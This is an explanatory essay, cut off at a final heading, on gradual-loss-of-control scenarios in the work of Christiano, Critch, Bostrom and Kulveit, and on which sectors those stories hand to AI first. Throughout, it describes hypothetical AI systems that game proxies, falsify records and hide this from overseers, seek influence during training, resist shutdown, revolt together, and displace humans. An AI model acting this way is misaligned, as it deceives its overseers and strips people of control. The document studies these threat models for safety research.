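# Which sectors are handed to AI first in stories of gradual loss of control

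## What these stories claim, and what "first" can mean

Gradual loss of control is a family of scenarios in which people lose their influence over society through many small handovers to AI systems, without any single seizure of power. For example, a company might let software choose its suppliers, or a ministry might let software draft its regulations. Each step looks sensible to the people who take it, and may well be sensible on its own. But the steps add up until nobody can steer the outcome any more and going back is too difficult to attempt.

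The better-known scenario is a sudden takeover by one system. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine asked to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. In the forum post *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the usual version a "stereotyped image", in which a malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity. He thought failure would probably look different. He also thought that very fast AI progress would make failure look more like the stereotype, because the gradual story needs time. Institutions can only hand functions to systems they have had the chance to deploy.

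Researchers have since given the contrast several names. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a "decisive" hypothesis, in which one abrupt event does the damage, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, divides loss of control into passive and active. As *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) restates the division, passive loss of control happens when people delegate important decisions out of trust or under competitive pressure, and the decisions then become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. In active loss of control, the systems themselves work around or oppose human oversight.

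In passive loss of control, humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out. The line between gradual and sudden is also less clear than these pairs of words suggest, because Kasirzadeh's slow erosion ends in an abrupt collapse, and Christiano's may too.

Christiano's post is the earliest of three texts that tell the gradual story in some detail. In his version, institutions pursue what they can measure until human reasoning has little influence over where society is going. Two years later, the AI researcher Andrew Critch published another forum post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), with several versions of a story in which automated companies trade with one another until humans have no place in the economy. The third text, a research paper called *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit,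 Douglas and colleagues, 2025), argues that economies, cultures and states serve people largely because they depend on people, and that AI could end this dependence. All three argue mainly from incentives, and none reports an experiment.

### Delegation and its scope

Delegation means letting an AI system do or decide something that a person or institution used to. The amount of authority given to the system varies widely, as the example of a company's purchasing department illustrates.

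At first the system only advises. It reads the catalogues and suggests a supplier of steel bolts, and a buyer considers the suggestion and places the order herself. Next the system carries out her decisions. She still picks the supplier, but the system places the order and follows up on the delivery. Then the system decides. Nobody in the department picks suppliers any more, and the buyer learns at the end of the month what the system bought and from whom. Finally the system controls resources. The company gives it an annual budget, and it works out whether the company needs bolts at all or should spend the money on something else.

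The handover becomes harder to reverse as the system gains more control. A buyer can ignore its advice and lose only a little time. Once the system controls the budget, taking the work back means rebuilding a department whose staff have left and whose knowledge of suppliers is out of date. Kulveit and colleagues add that skills can begin to decline before the handover starts, since neither firms nor workers have much reason to invest in a skill they expect software to take over.

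Formal job descriptions are a poor guide to how much has been handed to AI. A buyer who approves four hundred of the software's suggestions a day without reading them has delegated the decision, even if her contract still calls the software an assistant.

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to give AI more and more of their business decisions, including hiring, investment and the choice of suppliers. Their main reason is competition: a company that insists on strict human oversight will probably be slower than rivals that don't, and may end up uncompetitive. This is a plausible claim about incentives, but firms also have an incentive to keep human oversight. A firm loses money when its software buys ten thousand of the wrong bolts, so as long as mistakes cost more than delays, it has a selfish reason to keep a person in charge of the budget. How much firms delegate depends on which cost is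 larger, and that can differ between sectors.

Scope also affects what it means for a sector to go first. Suppose that hospitals start taking AI advice on diagnoses in 2027 and go no further for twenty years, while investment funds hand nothing to AI until 2031 and then give it full control of their money. Hospitals would be the first to take advice, but funds would be the first to give up control. The claim that medicine or finance "goes first" is therefore unclear unless the writer specifies how much authority is handed over.

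### What can go wrong with a system that does its job

A purchasing system might buy badly because it is trying to do something other than what the company wants. Christiano calls the absence of this problem intent alignment. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he defines an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. In his example, an AI buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator really prefers oranges. Christiano counts this AI as aligned because his definition concerns motive, and the AI's mistake was factual. More knowledge would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. He concedes that the definition is "extremely imprecise", partly because nobody knows quite how to apply words like "trying" to a machine.

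A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want. The company wants sound parts at a fair price for years to come, but this quarter it can only measure the price per bolt. Software that searches hard enough for a low price will eventually find the supplier whose bolts crack in their third year. Christiano gives the example of reducing reported crimes, which a police force can do without preventing any crime. People already game such measures, but he worries that machine learning makes the search for ways to move a number far more powerful, and so widens the gap between the number and what it stands for.

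An AI system can be aligned with its managers' intent and still pursue a bad proxy. If the system optimizes only for price when its managers want good bolts, intent alignment has failed. But the managers may want the lowest price because their bonuses depend on it. An aligned system would then get them the lowest price, even though the bolts still crack.

In a multipolar world, many AI systems, firms or states compete and none dominates. The opposite is a unipolar world, with a single dominant power. Restraint is harder in a multipolar world because a company that takes its budget back from the software still has to compete with companies that haven't. Intent alignment also might not be enough, because every system could do what its own operator wants while the operators together produce a result that none of them would have chosen. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems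 with their designers' intentions would not prevent the scenario they describe.

### Three kinds of order

A sector can come first in these stories in three senses. It is first in the order of telling if the text discusses it before the others, first in the order of events if the text says people hand it to AI before the others, and first in the order of causes if the text says its handover leads to other handovers.

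An essay about a small town might open with shops that let software set their prices, move on to the local newspaper, where software writes the reports, and end with the town council, where software draws up the budget. Most readers would conclude that the shops turned to software first and the council last, and that the change in commerce somehow led to the change in politics.

The same story could include dates and reasons. The council adopted its budget software in 2031. The software raised rents on the high street, which left the shopkeepers short of money, and in 2032 they dismissed their staff and let a program set prices. The newspaper followed in 2033, but only because its owner, in another city, made the same change at all his newspapers. The author opened with the shops because everyone knows what a shop is, but the order of events is council, shops, newspaper. In the order of causes,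 the council's decision led to the shops' decision, and the newspaper's was unrelated to either.

If the essay had given no dates, the reader would have had only the order of telling, and would probably have assumed without noticing that events happened in that order. Signs that an author is claiming a sequence of events are fairly easy to look for: a date, a phrase like "once this has happened", or a stated mechanism by which one change forces the next. The word "eventually" is a weaker sign, because it places something late without saying what it comes after.

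The difference matters in practice because someone who wants to prevent the town's fate should intervene at the council, which the essay mentions last, while someone who only wants early warning needs to know the order in which events happened. The order in which the essay describes them doesn't help with either goal.

An author can say what an ordering means. Bostrom says he ranks his list of sudden catastrophes roughly by probability, not by date, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He offers the ranking more as a basis for discussion than as a firm assertion. In the same article he warns of a "good-story bias", a tendency to overrate the probability of scenarios that make good stories because films and novels have made them familiar. He had sudden, dramatic disasters in mind, but the warning seems to apply equally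 to a slow story with a neat sequence. A story in which change in each sector causes change in the next is easier to remember than one in which five sectors change at once for unrelated reasons, but that is not evidence that it is more likely.

### Two precursors

Christiano wrote that none of the concerns in his post were new. Seventeen years earlier, Bostrom had given slow catastrophe its own category. He distinguished "bangs", relatively sudden disasters that wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, from "whimpers", in which a posthuman civilization arises and then evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value have entirely or almost entirely disappeared. His other two categories, "crunches" and "shrieks", cover futures in which humanity never develops that far or does so only in a narrow and undesirable form. Christiano also uses "whimper" and "bang" to describe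 the two halves of his post.

Competition drives Bostrom's main whimper. Machine intelligences, and human minds copied onto computers, could reproduce almost instantly, so selection among them would work far faster than biological evolution does. Those that spend part of their resources on "hobbies", Bostrom's term for activities that don't add to their resources, fall behind those that spend everything on growth. Under near-perfect property rights, the hobbyists would keep roughly what they have, but their share of all resources would shrink. Without such rights, they would lose what they have and die out. A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but only if other societies did the same, since one that refused would outgrow the rest.

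This is already a multipolar argument, and much of the later reasoning about competitive pressure resembles it. But it includes no sequence of sectors. Bostrom's competitors are types of agent, and the argument is the same whether they run factories or governments.

Sectors first appear in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, which starts with manufacturing. A company that makes batteries for electric cars replaces the batteries' inventor with an algorithm that optimises their design, then its workers with robots, then its chief executive with a program that runs the business. Each change is good for profits. Next, an algorithm-controlled venture capital fund replaces the human shareholders. The human customers disappear too, because the batteries now power trucks that carry raw materials between other companies. By the end, the whole economy consists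 of automated banks lending to automated companies that produce goods for other automated companies, and it shows every sign of growth but serves no people.

The orders differ in this post. In the order of telling, the inventor is replaced first. But Alexander notes that plenty of real industries have already replaced workers with robots, so in the order of events the workers were replaced first. His examples of companies that might soon run themselves come from finance: a leaderless investment fund called the DAO, which allocated money by its members' votes, and a group trying to make investment decisions with machine learning. So although his story starts in a battery factory, the automation of ownership he could point to in 2016 was in investment. As for causes, he gives no reason why replacing the inventor should lead to replacing the workers. The profit motive explains each step separately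 and would explain them just as well in another order.

Alexander also raises the obvious objection that companies exist to sell things to people. The first companies had to sell to humans, and later ones could sell to those companies, so every chain of sales should depend on human demand in the end. The only exceptions he can see would arise by accident. A company that turns steel into mining robots and a company that uses mining robots to produce steel could, in principle, trade with each other forever without a human customer. He admits that he can't judge whether a real economy could form such a loop. Alternatively, there might be a hundred layers of companies between a mine and the nearest consumer, each serving the one below it slightly wrongly, until the hundredth is doing something no consumer ever wanted.

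Both later economic versions of the story drew on Alexander's post. Critch credits him with the term "ascended economy", and Kulveit and colleagues cite him for the possibility that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. Alexander did not expect his scenario to happen, because he thought superintelligence would probably "explode while still in the lab", before anyone had time to build an economy around it. He offered the scenario as the likely result if AI arrived without such an explosion and the economy grew fast.

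## 2019: companies, investors, police and legislatures in "What failure looks like"

Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like* is about systems that pursue measurable but wrong targets, and Part II is about systems whose behaviour tends to increase their own influence. Both parts assume that people have failed to solve intent alignment, but Christiano wrote in the comments that his median outcome was that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

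Part I begins with a campaign that wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice. The campaign can try many messages and use more of whatever works, or it can build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search for the message most likely to win him over. These methods suit any goal that is easy to measure within a short time. But trial and error doesn't work for a friend who wants to help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because she has no quick way to measure success. She has to understand what she is doing and why it should help.

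Christiano also notes that it is easier to measure whether someone feels less uncertain than whether they know more, and easier to measure reported life satisfaction than whether a life is going well. Machine learning can test an enormous number of strategies and keep those that score well, so it helps far more with goals that are easy to measure than with goals that are hard to measure. Christiano expects human reasoning about the future to become weaker and weaker compared with such methods.

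### Four institutions

His first example is the corporation. People want corporations to deliver value to consumers, and use profit as a proxy for that. Eventually, he writes, pursuing profit mostly means manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. He doesn't say how much authority the AI systems have by then, but it is probably a lot, since a system that only advised a manager would need the manager's help to extort anyone. In Part II, he mentions an automated corporation that takes the money and runs, so the AI must at least control the company's bank account.

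The next group is investors, who "own" shares in these corporations (the quotation marks are Christiano's) and sometimes try to use their profits to change the world. The proxy seems to be the investors' impression that they have made a difference, and eventually the advisers around them manipulate them into believing it. The AI systems have very little formal authority because they only advise. But an investor who learns about results only from her advisers can lose control while still signing every decision herself. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano described something similar as his default picture of failure, in which a rich person gives instructions, finds that nothing ever happens, and can't discover whom to talk to or hold accountable.

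The two proxies for law enforcement are the number of complaints and how secure people say they feel. The police eventually improve both by hiding information about their failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing and manipulating citizens. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), the AI researcher Sam Clarke interprets the delegation as nearly total by the end, with AI systems perhaps making all law enforcement decisions.

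Christiano is more tentative about legislation, which "may" become optimized to look as if it addresses real problems and helps constituents. In his scenario, it eventually undermines people's ability to perceive problems and gives them ever more convincing stories about where the world is going. This could happen with a fairly narrow handover, in which software drafts bills and predicts how voters will react but human legislators still cast every vote.

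Christiano gives no dates for his four examples, and their order in the text doesn't indicate which happens first. The word "eventually" appears in all four, but each time it separates an early phase from a late phase of the same institution. For example, the police first reduce complaints honestly and later dishonestly, but Christiano doesn't say whether they reach the dishonest phase before the legislature does. The clearest link between the institutions is that corporations capture regulators, which describes what automated firms do to governments and gives legislators no particular reason to hand their own work to AI.

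Later lists of sectors support this reading. *What Failure Looks Like: Distilling the Discussion* (Ben Pace, 2020) summarises the post and its comments. Its list of what AI would run begins with healthcare, which Christiano hadn't mentioned, though Pace warned that he had probably made most of his errors where he tried to be more concrete than the original. Christiano's own list also changed. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he described a world in which AI systems run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most code, handle complicated litigation and manage most investment firms, all before anything has gone wrong. If he had meant the 2019 order as a forecast, he would presumably have kept to it or explained the change.

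The whole process might also be quick. When the researcher Carl Shulman complained that the post played down robot armies, Christiano conceded that Part I was misleading about time. The period it describes could seem brief to an onlooker, with perhaps a year between things going wrong and an outright takeover. In the interview with Filan, he guessed that AI would take one to five years to go from doubling human productivity to making human labour obsolete. If four sectors change within a few years of each other, the first to change gives little warning about the rest.

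### Complaints to the police

Suppose a city judges its police by the number of complaints about crime, and has an AI system run patrols and paperwork to reduce that number. In this example, with invented figures, complaints fall from 1,000 to 600 in the first year. Better patrols reduce complaints by 100 by preventing some crime. The other 300 complaints disappear because the system has made the complaint form longer and fewer victims fill it in. The city announces a 40 per cent improvement, but if victims had kept complaining at the old rate, complaints would have fallen only to 900, a 10 per cent improvement.

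The second year is likely to be worse. Longer forms removed three times as many complaints as patrols did and cost almost nothing, so a system that learns from the total will rely more on forms. Suppose the council finds out, limits the form to one page and starts a survey of how safe residents feel. This is sensible, but the system can now raise its score by keeping burglaries out of the news, and the council will need another measure to catch that.

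Christiano expects repairs like the council's to work for a while. People notice a problem, improve the proxy and ban the worst tactics. As the system grows more complex, human reasoning alone can no longer find good repairs, and people have to look for them by trial and error too. They then need a measure of whether a repair has worked, which is another proxy, perhaps one covering a longer period. Eventually large-scale repairs also meet resistance from millions of automated systems whose scores would fall.

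The commenter Donald Hobson, who also used the example of a system that lengthens crime-report forms, was more optimistic. He thought people would quickly see what it was doing and would have to patch it many times before it found a method nobody noticed. He expected those failures to make people slower to trust such systems. This seems right for tactics as crude as long forms. For subtler ones, it depends on how well people can check crime figures without relying on the system that produces them.

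Clarke's real-world example is CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and police activity. Its numbers affect officers' pay and promotion. One year, reported crime in New York was down by 80 per cent, but officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40 per cent. The case is good evidence that institutions chase proxies, but it involved no machine learning, so it is weak evidence that AI will make the problem worse.

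Clarke argued that the problem would get worse because people can usually see into human institutions well enough to catch tampering, as they eventually did with CompStat, whereas machine-learning systems are hard to interpret. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that such systems are easier to interpret than human brains. If AI replaces individual officers, then, tampering may be no harder to catch than it is now, but a single system that replaced a whole police department might well be harder to understand than the department. Shah thought Part I was closer to replacing individuals, and Clarke came to agree. Shah added that by the time AI replaces whole institutions, it will probably be far too late for people to do anything about it. On his account, AI replaces individual jobs before whole institutions, and that order could be the same in every sector.

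### Why the work is hard to take back

Filan asked Christiano why people couldn't "un-delegate" the work if it went badly. One of Christiano's two reasons was that they would have nobody else as efficient to give it to, and giving up AI together would be a hard coordination problem. The post makes a similar point about states: some may slow down, but they soon fall behind economically and militarily.

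His other reason is that the AI systems could stop people from giving the work to someone else. He imagined a world with 10 billion people and 100 billion AI systems of roughly human ability. If people then discover that things have been going badly, the problem may be much bigger than a few employees embezzling money, because the systems may have taken over the means people would have used to replace them.

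People may also disagree about whether anything is wrong. In the post, they do get richer for a while, and intellectuals can reasonably argue about whether the goals of AI systems are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Clarke counts this ambiguity among five mechanisms that could make the outcome permanent. Along with short-term competition and lobbying by those who profit, it mostly causes delay. He thinks the other two, dependence and active opposition from the AI systems, could make the loss truly permanent. Dependence includes the loss of skills. A society in which AI does most medical and legal work would probably close most of its medical and law schools to save money.

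Shah thought dependence and opposition mattered most, and Christiano later said that power-seeking by misaligned systems was the main way the problem becomes permanent. If so, Part I is not really a separate catastrophe from Part II. People might recover from bad proxies alone, after some harm, so the problem must become permanent largely because of the systems Christiano describes in Part II.

### Influence-seeking systems

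Machine learning searches through a huge number of policies, or ways of deciding what to do, and keeps adjusting those that score well. Christiano worries that a policy that understands the world well enough could score well for the wrong reason. His example, in the comments on *What failure looks like*, is a competent policy whose long-run aim is to make paperclips. It could work out that performing well in training is the way to get paperclips later, so it performs well and training keeps it. Its scores look the same as those of a policy that aims to do the task.

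The designer in this example never set a goal that made influence useful. Christiano said he was mostly worried about influence-seeking that emerges through selection during training, whatever goal the designer had in mind.

Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. They might be common because influence is useful for a wide variety of goals, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes policies gradually, so a policy might already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. This only partly reassured Christiano, because once a policy is that sophisticated, a little more influence-seeking would raise its score as much as a slightly better grasp of the goal. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely,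 that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a serious effort to prevent it. He offered no measurements to support these judgments about a hypothetical technology.

An example from the interview with Filan shows how the repairs from Part I could make this worse. An AI system manages a warehouse, and its developers train it on records of how quickly goods arrive. It falsifies the records. The developers find out and add the incident to the training data as an example of what not to do. The system might learn to deliver goods on time, or it might learn to make sure nobody can ever report it if it falsifies records again. Either lesson avoids the penalty, and Christiano didn't know which one training would teach.

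He thought developers would usually respond to such failures by judging systems over longer periods, for example a month instead of a week. That would fix every problem they had seen so far, so they would have good reason to trust it. The remaining danger would be a deception that outlasts any review period or that nobody can reverse.

Part II of *What failure looks like* describes events in order. Early on, influence-seeking systems gain influence by being useful and looking harmless. They sell services that earn money for themselves and their owners, make sensible policy recommendations so that more people consult them, and try to help people feel happy. Occasionally one fails badly. A law enforcement system, for example, might start seizing resources and resist being shut down. People deal with these failures one at a time, and if they do it well, they may never see a medium-sized failure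 that would frighten them into doing more. Meanwhile, society comes to depend so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover from a correlated automation failure.

In a correlated automation failure, many automated systems fail together for connected reasons. Engineers can repair a payment system while everything else keeps running, but if payments, freight and the power grid all fail in the same week, each repair may depend on something else that is broken. Christiano thinks such a failure is most likely during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Some systems fail because the shock creates conditions unlike those they were trained for. Their failures make conditions stranger for other systems, which then fail too, and frightened people add mistakes of their own. Influence-seeking systems now have less reason to behave well, because they can gain more from their position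 after the catastrophe than from cooperating with existing institutions. Christiano also describes a version without any visible disaster, in which leaders, including military leaders, find that automated institutions do not follow their orders.

Christiano puts both paid services in markets and policy advice to government in the opening stage, so this sequence doesn't rank the sectors either. He claims that AI does helpful work before the breakdown, and that the breakdown becomes unrecoverable once people depend on AI deeply enough, whichever sector that dependence began in.

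Clarke finds a historical parallel in the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. They sold land to the British in exchange for guns and metal tools, and each tribe had good reason to trade, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. At first the trade made the Māori better off. Once the British had established themselves, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war, and by 1872 they had substantial influence over the country's future. Shah thought the analogy fitted surprisingly well. It matches the move from useful trade to open conflict, but the British always had their own interests, and Part II leaves it uncertain whether AI systems will have any. Clarke calls such precedents far from decisive.

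### Objections

The researcher Tobias Baumann asked why AI should make any of this worse, since human organisations already chase whatever is easy to measure, companies already seek influence, and societies usually manage to keep both in check to some degree. He also thought that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano replied that "machine learning" largely refers to techniques that try many things and do more of what works. He agreed that AI needn't be best at optimizing measurable goals and said he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong. This concession makes Part I a claim about one way of building AI. If developers find a good way to train systems on goals that are hard to measure, much of Part I no longer applies, though Christiano thought that finding one would in some sense require solving alignment.

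In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) compared AI systems to agents in the economic sense, people paid to act on someone else's behalf. Economists have long studied what employers lose when agents know things that they don't. Hanson expected these losses to grow roughly in line with the value of the work, leaving the employer better off overall, and he knew of no finding that smarter people make worse agents. He imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers and doubted that the child would be better off with stupid advisers. Christiano answered that economists' models of agency assume a perfectly rational employer as well as a perfectly rational agent. He also argued that the child loses out when the king next door gets much smarter advisers, because the child must then defer more and more to their own advisers to keep up. His reply is persuasive about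 why the monarch would delegate, but it doesn't establish how much the monarch would lose by delegating.

Shah objected to the premise that human reasoning stays as weak as it is now. He somewhat expected people to solve Part I by default, because they could use increasingly capable AI to improve their own thinking. Christiano didn't reply to this in the thread. One difficulty with Shah's argument is that helping Bob think well about his vote is the kind of task that Part I says machine learning is bad at. But AI could help Bob in smaller ways that he can check, such as finding a candidate's voting record. Jan Kulveit, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, was cautiously optimistic for another reason. He thought human values might turn out to be a complex combination of measurable goals and models of the world, in which case good enough proxies could represent them.

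Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, questioned the ending of Part II. He argued that the systems with the most influence have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another and help prevent it. He added that the world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but that this doesn't make simultaneous coups likely. Wei Dai, a regular writer on the forum, answered that a catastrophe might be a faster or surer route to influence than working within the rules, especially if the systems expected humans to take their influence back. He cited China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination. Ngo thought coordination was still the main question, and that it would be difficult for systems about as powerful as today's companies and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries.

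Christiano gave a fuller answer in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. He compared the situation to a revolt with two stable outcomes. Rebelling is a losing strategy for an AI system that expects the others to stay loyal and crush it, but reasonable for one that expects the others to rebel too. A war could set off a revolt by making it harder for humans to respond, and each system that defects makes success look more likely to the rest. This explains how systems with a lot to lose might still turn on people together, but only if many of them share the same flaw. Christiano put the probability of such outcomes in the tens of per cent.

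Ngo reread the post about a year after it appeared and believed the scenario less than before because it was "all very vague". The post doesn't specify which systems AI would have to control before a failure became irrecoverable, and Ngo wanted to know whether they would include the armed forces, for example, or only basic infrastructure.

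## 2021: managers, engineers or banks first in the production web stories

Ngo's complaint about vagueness applies less to Andrew Critch, who names the industries that AI takes over and explains what they supply to one another. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells one story in four versions, numbered 1a to 1d. The story centres on what Critch calls a production web, a network of automated companies that trade with one another and need no human input. The versions differ in which functions AI takes over and when, but all four end in human extinction.

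### Version 1a: management first

The story begins when AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology companies build products on it.

1. Firms buy "management assistant" software, which reads their cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that they can let it run their staff directly, and even settle some of their conflicts. It spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces chief executives. Firms that make little use of it fall behind.
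2. The most automated firms negotiate and deliver fastest. Those in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to form a small economy of their own.
3. A new kind of manufacturer joins them, with robots that can build almost anything, given materials, a site, a few 3D printers and electricity. Together these firms can operate without any input from companies outside the web.
4. One firm in the web develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of the web's firms. The workers leave with generous retirement packages.
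5. Banks run by people are too slow for the pace of trade, so the firms switch to purely digital currencies.
6. Regulators can't work out how the firms produce so much so cheaply, because payments no longer leave a trail that auditors can follow.
7. The firms no longer need to please people, and less and less of what they do benefits anyone. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans can't survive.

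Before the end, people become certain that the firms are pursuing the wrong objectives, but by then the firms' facilities are too well defended and too necessary for daily life for anyone to shut them down.

Unlike Christiano's four institutions, these steps happen in order, although steps 2 and 3 happen more or less together. Some steps also cause later ones. Faster trade makes human banks an obstacle, and leaving the banks removes the records that regulators rely on. But the management software doesn't cause the engineering software, which one of the firms develops and could have developed earlier.

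The software goes from advising managers to deciding for them within step 1, and by step 5 the firms' systems control money that never passes through a human bank. Boards of directors still exist, but their members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or just appeasing it.

### Engineers, banks and a digital currency

Version 1b starts with engineering. Engineers use the new algorithm, which writes code from their instructions, to automate their own jobs. Firms then use the coding software to build negotiation software, because they still have to make deals with customers and other companies. Management software arrives later, when one firm in the web develops a program that decides what to build next and instructs the coding software to build it. The rest of the story is the same as in 1a.

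Version 1c goes back to management software, but this time some banks automate, and the web's firms take their business there instead of abandoning banks altogether. Governments can demand detailed reports on what the firms spend and how their plans will benefit society. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to loosen theirs too or become less important. Regulators still fail, even though they can ask for the kind of records whose absence caused their failure in 1a.

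Version 1d is much faster and starts with money. It centres on decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run on software and make payments through contracts that execute automatically. The DAOs look for profitable business relationships, arrange them by email and take a cut.

| Time | What happens in version 1d |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | A company called CoinMart launches a digital currency, GasCoin, and releases free bargaining software that developers can use to build DAOs. |
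| Day 30 | Developers have launched five DAOs. |
| Day 60 | There are dozens. Within a week of starting to bargain, most DAOs work out that better bargaining algorithms would earn them more, and they buy computing resources to experiment. |
| Day 90 | Many DAOs can deal with human institutions very reliably, including the stock market. One sets up anonymous news sites, and many start their own AI research. |
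| Days 90–100 | The news sites start leaking true information about companies, chosen to make those companies more willing to deal with DAOs. |
| Days 120–180 | Other DAOs set up news sites too. By day 150, DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company. |
| First six months | DAOs make deals with mining, construction and robotics companies, and work begins on large, well-defended facilities. |
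| Months 6–12 | One rich DAO buys control of major property companies. It builds 10,000 free houses a day, later 100,000, and robotic farms to feed people. |
| Year 2 | A DAO gets the nuclear powers to disarm, with armed drones to encourage some leaders. Three DAOs then start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. |

Leaving the ordinary currency system is the fifth step in 1a, but in 1d a new currency starts the story. The news sites are also unusual, because no newspaper hands its work to AI. Instead, the DAOs publish their own news, and readers don't know who runs the sites. AI can therefore take over a function without anyone delegating it, by competing with the people who already perform it.

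### Robust processes

Critch tells several versions to show that the order does not change the ending. He coined the term robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, for a process that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person gets distracted, the rest keep walking and she catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people in front choose the route, but different people may be in front at different times. Critch adds that it can be easier to persuade the whole group not to go than to persuade one person.

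In the production web, the process is competition to produce more and faster, which Critch describes as a control loop. A thermostat, for example, returns a room to the same temperature whether an open window or a cold night has cooled it. Similarly, competition removes slow ways of producing things wherever they are. Critch writes that the pressure doesn't "care" whether management or engineering jobs go first, as long as both eventually go. It also doesn't "care" whether automated rivals replace the banks or the banks automate themselves. The quotation marks are his, and he warns readers not to treat such processes as agents.

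Critch predicts a tendency to replace people with machines, but he treats the order in 1a as a detail that could easily have been different. If he is right, guarding whichever function seems likely to be automated first will achieve little, because competition can lead to another being automated first instead. He recommends reducing the intensity of competition and giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside.

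However, part of the order is the same in every version. The firms stop serving people only after they can supply one another, and they probably couldn't stop sooner, because until then they would need human customers or suppliers. Critch also says it doesn't matter when governments fall behind, but in all four versions this happens after firms have started to automate. His argument that the steps are interchangeable is most convincing for functions inside companies.

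It also depends heavily on the word "eventually". A later reviewer who admired the post thought it wrongly assumed that firms always make the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may resist automation. Critch cites policy research suggesting that competition will differ between industries. A protected industry could keep its human managers for decades after its suppliers had dismissed theirs, even if it automated in the end.

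### How a small advantage grows

Some arithmetic shows why the source of an advantage might not matter. Suppose an economy consists of two groups of firms with equal output. The firms in one group automate something that the others leave to people, and they grow by 10 per cent a year while the others grow by 4 per cent. After *n* years, the faster group's share of total output is

1.10ⁿ / (1.10ⁿ + 1.04ⁿ)

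After 20 years, the faster group is 6.7 times its original size and the slower group 2.2 times, so the faster group has about 75 per cent of the output. After 40 years, the multiples are 45 and 4.8, and the faster group's share is about 90 per cent. These figures are the same whether the faster firms automated their managers, engineers or banking.

It assumes that the gap in growth rates lasts for 40 years, that the slower firms never copy the faster ones, and that taxes, laws and customers' preferences don't interfere. Dropping the assumption about copying strengthens Critch's argument, because firms that copy their rivals also automate. The other assumptions are more doubtful. Even the slower firms produce almost five times as much after 40 years as they did at the start, so their owners, like Bostrom's hobbyists under secure property rights, lose only their share of the total. They would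 lose the means to live only if something else happened, such as the faster firms buying up the farmland.

The result depends mostly on the gap in growth rates. If looking after people reduces firms' annual growth from 10 per cent to 9.9, the faster group's share after 40 years is still below 51 per cent. Christiano and Critch disagreed about how large this reduction would be.

### Governments fall behind

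No government gives its own work to AI in any of the four versions. In 1a, human regulators audit the companies but fail because they can't follow what the companies do. Antitrust policy doesn't help either, because it judges companies by consumer welfare, and these companies sell excellent goods at very low prices. In 1c, governments choose to loosen their rules under pressure from other countries. When citizens later ask them to shut the web down, the governments can find no way to do it short of civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. In 1d, the DAOs give homeowners cars, yachts and sometimes new houses to discourage them from supporting regulation.

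In Christiano's story, police and legislators fail partly because they use AI themselves. In Critch's, officials could lose control of the economy even if they used no AI in their own work, so a survey of how much AI governments use would not detect that problem.

Critch later co-wrote a story in which governments do delegate to AI. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes several ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans, including one that nobody intends. In that one, language models take over business correspondence by 2026, and humanoid robots become common from 2027. By 2028 or 2029, people are debating whether robots deserve moral rights. AI politicians appear around the same time. They can't stand for election at first, so they advise human politicians, who practically promise to approve whatever their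 AI recommends. Some countries then give AI systems legal rights and allow them to hold office. In 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon overtake people in almost all the remaining work. Humans become a minority of both voters and consumers, and most of them starve when farming becomes less profitable than solar panels.

In this story, AI gets into politics before robots take over most of the remaining jobs. Legal rights also contribute, because they let robots hold office and earn money for themselves. Critch and Tsimerman present the dated events as possibilities that people can work to avoid, rather than as a forecast.

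### Where do the shareholders lose?

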